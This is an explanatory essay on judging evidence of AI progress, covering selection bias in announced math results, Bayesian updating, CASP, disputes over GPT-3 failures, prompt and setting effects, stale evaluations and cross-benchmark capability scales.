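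A single announced success is weak evidence that an AI system is reliable, because a company whose system almost always fails can still expect a success to announce if it tries enough problems. If a system has a chance p of solving each problem, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving at least one of n problems is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 350 problems, that chance is 97%. It is still about 30% for the same number of problems if the success rate is only 0.1%.

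It is just as easy to read too much into a run of failures. Suppose a specialist tries ten problems and the system solves none. A system that solves 26% of such problems would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The specialist can reasonably conclude that the system doesn't solve half of such problems, but not that it solves almost none. A system that solves a quarter of a mathematician's open problems would be extraordinary, and a ten-problem check could miss it.

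Even 68 problems is a small sample. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, which is within that range. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and their 136 attempts produced two successes, both would be Astra's about a quarter of the time.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the two problems it had solved. It disproved problem 74 in all five new attempts and proved problem 126 in all three, each time for less than the benchmark's $300 limit. The other four models had each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. Astra's advantage on these two problems is therefore very unlikely to be luck. Retrying a chosen case is a cheap way to check whether the first success was a fluke, but it can't show how many other problems the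 system would solve.

### How far one case should move a forecast

Someone who thinks AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast might read that a much-publicised discovery has been discredited. Under Bayes' rule, they should update by multiplying their starting odds of slow progress by the probability of seeing this result if progress is slow, divided by the probability of seeing it if progress is fast.

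Suppose that announced claims fail when checked 80% of the time if progress is slow and 70% of the time if it is fast. These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect the two rates to be close. Fast progress attracts investors, publicity and careless claims, so many announcements will fail either way. If a forecaster starts with even odds of slow and fast progress, one failed claim changes the odds to 80 to 70, which raises the chance that progress is slow by three percentage points, to 53%.

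A claim that survives is somewhat more informative in this example. The chance of surviving is 20% if progress is slow and 30% if it is fast, so a surviving claim raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 60%.

Ten independent collapses in a row would raise the chance of slow progress to 79%, and it would take 17 to pass 90%, but only if nobody selected them. Out of 100 announced claims, a critic could expect to find about 80 collapses if progress were slow and about 70 if it were fast, enough in either case to fill an article with ten examples. A reader who knows that someone went looking for collapses should therefore hardly change their estimate. The full record would be far more useful. If a reader knew that exactly 80 of the 100 claims had collapsed, the same arithmetic would give a 93% chance of slow progress.

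A single case can change a forecast a lot if its outcome would be very unlikely under one view but much more likely under another. Suppose mathematicians choose a problem that has gone unsolved despite decades of serious work, and they do so before any AI system has attempted it. They estimate that an AI system has a 2% chance of solving it within a year if progress is slow and a 20% chance if progress is fast. Someone who starts out thinking slow and fast progress are equally likely would put the chance of fast progress at 91% if a system solves the problem. If no system does, they would raise the chance of slow progress only to 55%, because failure was likely in either case.

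Naming the problem beforehand matters because a company that tries 100 problems, with a 2% chance of solving each, has an 87% chance of solving at least one. If the company announces only that one, the result will look remarkable. The unit distance result is still strong evidence, since mathematicians had tried hard to solve the problem and mostly believed the opposite of what the model proved. We could judge more easily how strong it is if OpenAI had published the list of problems it was trying.

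Bloom had criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress, partly because the problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much work they have received. He chose the 68 conjectures to identify the most interesting open ones in advance. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Solving one is therefore stronger evidence of progress than solving a problem that became prominent only after a model had solved it.

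### A level is not a rate

Better sampling helps, but it can't show how fast AI is improving if researchers test only once. Suppose they draw thousands of mathematical tasks at random, grade every answer perfectly, and find that the best AI system completes 20% of them. A year earlier the figure might have been 19% or 2%. Those two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts, and testing more tasks on the same day wouldn't reveal which was true. A forecast needs at least two comparable measurements, taken far enough apart in time.

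New solutions went from 0.6% in DeepMind's January paper to 2.5% in its May paper. The systems probably did improve in those few months, but the fourfold difference can't show by how much. The two teams used different problem sets and counted solutions differently, and only one required formal proofs.

Jin and colleagues applied the same procedure to every month's papers, so their figures are much easier to compare. Papers in which AI contributed to the mathematics made up 1.4% of submissions in March 2026, 4.1% in June and 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. A mathematician who looked only at March could have accurately said that AI played almost no part in new mathematics, but that would have been badly out of date by the end of the summer. The figures measure how many authors disclosed using AI, not what AI can do, and some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose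 it.

Even regular measurements can mislead if the test changes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven AI systems tested on both an older and a newer version of a widely used test by the evaluation group METR. The test estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. A doubling of the estimate on the old version corresponded on average to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Combining older systems' results from the old version with newer systems' results from the new one would therefore make progress appear to speed up, partly because the test had changed.

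Costa proposes running a planned set of the same systems, or the same tasks, through both versions. Seven shared systems are too few, since reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two METR scales would take about 31. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit came from METR's programme. These are useful, but they can't confirm one another as 52 results from separate groups could.

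### Better samples

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of problems attempted, as OpenAI partly did in October 2026. It released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used for their results, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* explains. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts and estimates of the computing power, but left out the prompts and the figures for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

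Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is a much better starting point than a list of successes. But it isn't quite a success rate, because one group can contain solutions to several problems and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI also later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Outsiders could not rerun the model, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about one agent solving a problem in one go as unverified until they can replicate them. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts or how much help it took to find the proof.

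Recording failures also lets researchers study them. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at a random sample of the problems their agent had failed to solve and found faults that its nine successes could not have revealed. The agent had often hidden the whole difficulty in one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on "established" results that did not exist.

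Specialists can also draw their cases at random, without help from an AI company. A chemist could list every analysis her laboratory did last year, pick 20 by lottery and give them to an AI system. If it did ten properly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the full list would run from about 30% to 70%. That range is wide, but she couldn't estimate the rate at all from a hundred forwarded screenshots, because she wouldn't know what they represent. If a colleague mixed the AI system's answers with human ones before she graded them, her opinion of AI would be less likely to affect the marks.

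Measuring progress requires giving the same cases to each new model. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models at once, with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Testing older and newer models together gives a rough history of progress without years of waiting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved two. That suggests recent improvement, but two solutions are too few to estimate how fast models are improving.

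Astra also disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The solution cost $405, which was over the benchmark's limit, so it does not count towards Astra's score of two. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in all, but the total bill rose from about $20,000 for the benchmark run to more than $220,000. Enthusiasts and sceptics could each quote the figure that suits them. The score of two is better for comparing models, because every model had the same limit, but it understates what Astra can do.

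A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as people publish solutions, because later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that this will become an issue over time. Researchers can drop the solved problems and compare all the models on the rest, but the remaining set will be harder than the original.

### CASP

Biologists found a way to avoid this problem long before language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict it. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just worked out, or soon will, and have not published. Competing groups receive only the amino acid sequences and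 must submit predictions before the structures become public.

CASP combines most of the remedies. Every protein is a held-out problem, whose solution is unpublished when competitors attempt it. The organisers know how many predictions each group made and score the bad ones along with the good. Independent specialists assess the entries by group number, not name. The proteins change each round, so nobody can memorise them, but the main scoring rule stays the same. That rule, the global distance test, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% would score 70. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result.

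The table gives the best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known related protein to use as a template. It also gives the precision of the best method for predicting contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein.

| Round | Best median score, hardest proteins | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 40 at most | 27% |
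| 2016 | about 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | 59 (AlphaFold) | 70% |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) | not compared here |

DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered the contest in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, won in 2020 with a median score of 92 across all the proteins. The specialists running the contest accepted the result as real within days. It is hard to imagine them doing so if DeepMind had simply announced some well-chosen predictions. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, also had a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for about ten years. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, his group made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour. This was one selected case, but there was no known answer to copy, and a weak system would have been very unlikely to get it right.

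CASP's main score gave little advance warning of the first jump. The best teams had been stuck at around 40 or below on the hardest proteins for a decade, and anyone who extended that trend from 2016 would have predicted another score of about 40. Contact predictions had nearly doubled in precision by then, which was worth taking seriously because knowing which parts of a chain touch greatly limits the shapes it can have. But CASP publishes many measures, and it is easier to see afterwards which one mattered.

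The 2018 round was a better guide to what came next. AlphaFold scored 59, but the next two teams each scored more than 52, so most of the improvement since 2016 was not due to one company. A forecaster who expected the 19-point gain since 2016 to repeat would have predicted about 78 for 2020. Many people would have found that forecast reckless, but it was too low, because AlphaFold 2 scored 87. The contest gave roughly two years' warning that large progress was under way, and it would have given more if the rounds had been closer together.

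## What does a failed test show, and for how long?

CASP's organisers can treat a bad prediction as a real failure, because every group gets the same information and has good reason to do its best. Someone who types a question into a chatbot and gets nonsense back knows much less about what went wrong.

One success is much better evidence about capability than one failure. A system that proves a theorem can prove at least that theorem, but a system that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a badly worded question or one attempt too few. This holds only if nothing else explains the success, such as a lucky guess, an answer copied from the training data or a person's hints that supplied the solution.

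### The dispute over GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test it, but OpenAI kept putting them off, so a colleague with access ran their tests. They published the results that August in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*.

Most of the tests were everyday scenes that broke off partway. In one, a person with a bad cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer due in court finds that his suit pants are stained but his bathing suit is clean, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no grasp of how the world works. They also concluded that a hundred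 times more data had helped "only a bit", because GPT-2, the previous model, had the same weaknesses.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thought a failed test couldn't show that a model lacks knowledge. His rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having the model generate text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, he argued that people should ask whether there is any way the model might work, rather than hunt like lawyers for a way it might not.

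GPT-3's training gave good reason to expect misleading failures. OpenAI had trained it to guess how a text continues, which is different from giving the right answer, as the blogger nost explained in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). People write plenty of foolish things online, and a model that predicts their writing well has to reproduce their mistakes. The cranberry juice scene, for example, includes a blocked nose and a mysterious extra ingredient, so it reads a little like the start of a poisoning.

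Marcus and Davis had anticipated this objection. They had themselves found a wording that got the right answer about the juice. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered the options "dangerous" and "safe", and GPT-3 chose "safe". They complained that nobody can know in advance which wordings will work. Someone who needs to know whether a drink is safe can't choose a prompt by checking which one gives the right answer.

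That is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The reworded question is also rather weak evidence that the model had it. Random guesses are right half the time on a two-option question, so someone who tried three such wordings and reported the best result would have a 7 in 8 chance of reporting a correct answer from guessing alone.

Trying a special prompt on new questions shows what ability it has revealed. In 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added some examples and a third option, "I don't know", and published every question he asked with that prompt. GPT-3 dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense and replied "I don't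 know" to easy ones, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. It answered seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that it sorted the three kinds of question better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", so the forum user had found a real ability but overstated it.

Gwern's rule has another problem if people take it literally. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so nobody could ever refute the claim that some prompt would work, and testing a claim is pointless if no failure can count against it.

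The critics' position can have the same problem. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *My Bet* that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he said they still had no real comprehension and were very easy to break. A determined critic can eventually trip up any system or person, so the claim that models are easy to break means little unless it includes how long the critic has to search.

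Both claims become testable once someone limits the search. One test is whether a user who doesn't know the answer can get it from GPT-3 within ten attempts. Another is whether two critics, given an hour, can find 20 everyday questions that GPT-3 gets wrong.

### When repeated failure becomes evidence

A failed test is stronger evidence that an AI system lacks an ability when the test was more likely to reveal that ability if the system had it. Doctors call the equivalent property of a medical test its sensitivity.

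Suppose a specialist initially thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If her test would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, one failure should lower her estimate from 50% to 41%. If her test would reveal it 90% of the time, one failure should lower her estimate to 9%. Five failures of the weaker test would lower her estimate from 50% to 14%, but only if the attempts are independent, and running the same bad prompt five times is closer to one failure than to five.

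The specialist can estimate her test's sensitivity by giving the system a similar task that it is known to manage, with the same prompt format, tools and time limit. If it fails that task too, the fault is probably in her method. She can also let someone who wants the system to succeed try the test. Failure by a dozen enthusiasts using different methods is much more informative than failure by one bored sceptic, and many enthusiasts have tried AI on the Erdős problems that remain open.

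Training the model on the task is a stronger test than prompting it. Nost compared this to putting food at the end of a maze, which gives a hungry mouse a reason to show that it knows the way. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model one five-hundredth its size that researchers had trained on each task. Nost reasoned that either GPT-3 was far more capable than the prompts revealed, or the extra size had achieved very little. If a model still fails after training on thousands of similar examples, a poorly worded prompt no longer plausibly explains the failure. A success after training is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it.

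Someone can understand all this and still forecast badly. Nost thought that prompts revealed far less than models knew, yet predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. (Nost no longer endorsed all of the essay by the time it appeared in November 2021.) Five years later, models were settling open conjectures in mathematics.

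### Failures caused by the test

GPT-3 is long obsolete. Newer models are trained to answer questions instead of only continuing a text, but they still fail for reasons that have little to do with ability.

Sometimes a model fails a test because the prompt discourages effort. When Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, they found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This is two users' experience, not a controlled comparison. Still, it complicates spot checks, because a mathematician testing a model on an open problem would naturally mention that the problem is open.

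Testers also stop too soon. Price would ask for a solution, give it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. A specialist who stops after finding an error in the first answer has tested only one attempt. More attempts and more money raised the number of FrontierMath Erdős problems GPT-6 Astra solved from two to five.

Long sessions raise the opposite worry, that the person is doing the work. Nost pointed out that someone who keeps adjusting a prompt is testing a combination of human and machine. Price probably didn't supply the main ideas, since he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions. That possibility couldn't be ruled out for a leading number theorist who spent a whole day giving hints.

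If a model needs a day of an expert's guidance to prove something the expert could prove in a day, it has the ability in some sense but saves nobody any time. That is a fair criticism of the model as a tool, but a poor basis for predicting that its successor will also need a day.

Other failures come from the settings. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out long working before they answer, and users can often switch it off. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a newsletter post, describes repeated trials of a riddle-like question that asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash a car. Anyone who tried every model on one company's menu without turning on reasoning would have got the same wrong answer five times, and could have mistaken the effect of one setting for a pattern across models.

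Readers usually can't check for this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Among the papers on reasoning models with full text available to them, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on. They also cite a METR finding that, on some tasks for AI agents, elicitation made more difference than switching model versions.

### Performance and competence

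Linguists met a similar problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. People who know English well still lose track of long sentences because they are tired or can't hold the whole sentence in memory. A researcher has to rule out such causes before treating a mistake as evidence about competence.

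Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes are asleep", where "likes" has to agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs" despite the nouns in between. The models did worse than people on the hardest sentences, but the comparison was flawed because the people had received instructions and practice first, while the models had received only the sentences.

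Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind re-ran the test in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, first posted in 2022. He gave a large language model a short prompt, with much less material than the people had seen in training. It then outperformed them, and it also coped with sentences nested more deeply than any they had faced. When Lampinen looked again at the human results, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first met them. The original test had measured practice as well as grammar. (Lampinen's model was also newer and larger than the ones in the first study, so the prompt may not deserve all the credit.)

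A dispute in June 2025 was harder to settle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

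Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of an AI model and later said had started as a joke. Two of its objections were serious. First, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one, so the longest answers would not fit within their output limits. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one.

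These objections undermine only part of the evidence. If each move takes about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle, but the models were already failing at around ten disks. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in only 11 moves. The program is weak evidence because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce the code from memory.

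Scores on long puzzles can also collapse for a simple statistical reason. The Apple team counted an answer as correct only if every move was right. The table shows how often a system would produce a perfect solution if it got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
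| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

The system in this table is equally good at every size of puzzle, yet its score falls from nearly perfect to nearly nothing. A person working by hand would show much the same pattern. This effect can't fully explain the Apple results, because the models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even though they had room for more. The models did struggle to carry out long procedures without a mistake. Whether that counts as an inability to reason depends on whether one would say the same of a careful person who slips up on move 700.

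Whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't use it may not matter much to users. A hospital needs a system that gives the right dose under ordinary conditions, and unused knowledge doesn't help with that. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast, because engineers can often fix a poor prompt or a missing tool in weeks.

### Which failures are likely to last

A few kinds of failure are permanent. No model will solve an impossible puzzle. Davis asked GPT-3 whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owned a schnauzer, and a better model will not have the answer either unless somebody has written it down.

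Other failures come from a known feature of a model's design. GPT-4 sometimes gave the wrong answer when users asked for the third letter of a word. Commenters on the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* blamed the way such models process text, in chunks that usually contain several letters. Such a weakness can persist through several generations of larger models, but it disappears quickly once someone changes the design or lets the model run a small program. It is therefore a limit of one way of building AI.

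The hardest cases are claims that a whole class of problems will stay hard. Marcus and Davis sorted their 2020 questions into classes such as physical, social and biological reasoning. One commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a fair way to judge such claims. If a class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that models keep failing year after year. The post's author had asked Marcus for questions that would make GPT-4 look foolish, most of which would do the same to GPT-5. For either test, the critic would have to commit to a prediction before the next model appears.

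Varying the question also helps. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses by using natural variations of simple problems. If a model fails only one version, the wording probably caused the failure. If it fails every version, with different names and numbers, it more likely lacks a method for solving the problem. A mixture of passes and failures suggests that the model has a method but uses it unreliably, which is roughly what Davis found with the nonsense questions.

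Even a consistent failure across many variations is evidence only about the models that researchers tested. To predict that the failure will last, a critic needs either a reason why the next model will share it or a record of several generations of models with no improvement.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

In October 2015 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, saw from those games that the program was not yet at his level, and predicted that he would beat it 5–0 or 4–1. They played in March 2016, and Lee lost 4–1.

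Few people were better qualified than Lee to judge the October games, and nothing suggests that he misread them. But the games were five months old by the time he played the program in March, and he faced a newer version. DeepMind later rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739 on the Elo scale, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. With a gap of 595 points, the March version would be expected to win about 97% of its games against the October one.

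A successful test stays informative much longer than a failed one. If a system proved a theorem in 2024, AI can still prove that theorem, whatever happens to later models. A failure remains true of the system that failed, but it becomes weaker evidence about AI in general as newer systems appear.

The GPT-3 questions give a small record of how fast this happens. In 2022 Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed in 2020. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures could detect improvement but not deterioration. So they re-ran their whole list, including the questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly the first time.

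They counted 71 successes in 157 tests in 2020, or 45%, and 40 successes in 80 tests in 2022, or 50%. With samples this small, a difference of five percentage points could easily be luck. They also found that some answers had got worse. GPT-3 was asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. It correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The questions were not a fair sample of common sense, since Davis and Marcus had designed them to be difficult and had dropped ones that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

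Their objection to Alexander was right, and the full list was the better measurement, but the slow progress from 45% to 50% was a bad forecast. In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 Marcus questions that Alexander had collected from the lists for GPT-2 and GPT-3. These were again old failures, so some of the gain could be the rebound that comes from retrying questions a model happened to get wrong. But if GPT-4's success rate had been only the four out of six that Alexander found, it would have had about a 0.2% chance of getting all 15 right.

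The more serious doubt is whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions. They were famous by then, and Marcus had warned against testing models on well-known examples word for word. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on them. Another replied that the published articles contain GPT-3's bad answers, so training on those articles alone would not obviously teach a model the good ones. A third had reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

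People had raised this suspicion about GPT-3 too. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes asking the model to explain absurd correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and the North Korean economy. GPT-3 at first invented various explanations. Later, it answered the same question sensibly every time, saying that there is no known reason for the correlation. The model may have improved, or somebody may have corrected that particular answer. To find out which, a tester would need to ask a new question of the same kind, because either change would improve the answer to the old one.

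Some results go out of date even faster. In the April car wash trials, the model DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer but then switched to a wrong one, treating the question as a riddle. In May it still labeled the question a riddle but kept the right answer. DeepSeek had updated the model in between, though one changed answer could also be chance.

### How old published tests are

Careful research takes longer to produce than a blog post, and newer models are often out by the time it appears. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records on language models in medicine. Where a title or abstract named a model, the study measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the record's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of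 2026.

The strongest studies tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify its version. A doctor who trusts only randomised trials, normally a sound policy, would typically be reading about AI from nearly two years ago.

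Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that researchers' choice of model causes this delay, rather than slow trials. Their evidence is that, among studies of model families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs. That reasoning is shaky, because a model can be current when a trial begins and discontinued by the time the results appear. Slow trials would then be counted in the discontinued group, leaving the faster ones in the comparison. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials. Either way, their suggestion that researchers plan trials so that they can swap in a newer model is sensible.

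Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far tested models trailed the best one available at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Across 12,668 papers, the median model was about 10 points behind the leader, somewhat more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give the date of the test, so the researchers assumed it took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Tested models do tend to be behind, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

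About half of the abstracts stated their conclusions in terms of AI in general rather than the model tested. The audit did not establish that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, so testing outdated models seems to be a general habit, not one confined to sceptics.

Neither audit shows how many of the old failures a current model would repeat. Gringras and Salahshoor re-ran no tests, and they warn that a paper can use an old model and still be right about new ones. The original researchers seldom re-run their tests either. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family at publication, but only three studies had clearly repeated any test on a successor. Iacono picked the 40 by hand to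 cover a wide range of tasks, so these figures don't describe the whole literature, but they help explain why the best available estimates of the share of old failures that have since been solved come from lists of six or 15 questions.

Sometimes researchers can no longer repeat the original test. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks when companies withdraw the models that medical papers rely on, including withdrawals before publication. Researchers can then give the old questions to a new model, but they can't find out whether the old one would have passed with a better prompt.

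Iacono doesn't propose a standard discount for old results, because different conclusions go out of date at different speeds. A finding that students trust a chatbot too much may hold for years, while a finding that AI can't do a task may be out of date by the next release. He recommends including the model and the date in the claim. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if it was true then, but "large language models achieve 68%" can become false even if it was correct at the time. Repeating a whole study for every new model would cost too much, so he suggests retesting a few representative failures and the cases that came closest to changing the conclusion.

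## Does a result in one field carry over to others?

Testing the newest model gives up-to-date results only for the field tested. A virologist who finds that this month's best model plans experiments badly does not know from this whether it can draft a contract. How well she can guess depends on how closely AI abilities in different fields are correlated. Scores in unrelated subjects tend to rise together from one model to the next, but any single model can be excellent at one task and very poor at another that looks easier.

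### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones soon score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If models A and B are tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results allow a comparison of A with C.

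The method estimates one number for each model, its capability C. It estimates two for each benchmark, a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how steeply scores climb as capability rises. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, should score 50%, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, should score about 4%. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they should score 93% and 83%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the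 Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Predictions based on one capability number per model explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The method does not guarantee this, and the predictions would have been poor if models that were good at maths were no better than others at coding. Ho and colleagues also compared the capability numbers with METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete. The numbers explained 85% of the variation in those estimates (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the median single benchmark.

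A simpler check is whether two benchmarks put models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically nearly as good a guide to its rank in a different category as to its rank on another benchmark in the same category.

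Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. The agreement can still help a forecaster who wants to know whether AI improved at maths and coding over the same years, but it is much weaker evidence that a model which has just done surprisingly well in maths will also beat its contemporaries at law.

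### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and the benchmarks weighted most heavily in it all had positive weights. Tests of human intelligence are similar, with one such sum typically capturing 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether this pattern reflects a real general ability.

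For AI, the article calls the two rival explanations the "deep" world, in which one general ability drives all the scores, and the "contingent" world, in which developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but results in neglected fields would differ. In the deep world, a model that proves a hard theorem has probably also become better at reading medieval charters. In the contingent world, it would have become better at reading them only if somebody had paid for training data on them.

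The analysis also found a second pattern, though it barely stood out from noise. Models that fitted it were good at long tasks with tools and bad at vision and advanced maths, and the five that fitted it best were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. That is some evidence for the contingent world, as is the money that developers spend on specialised training data.

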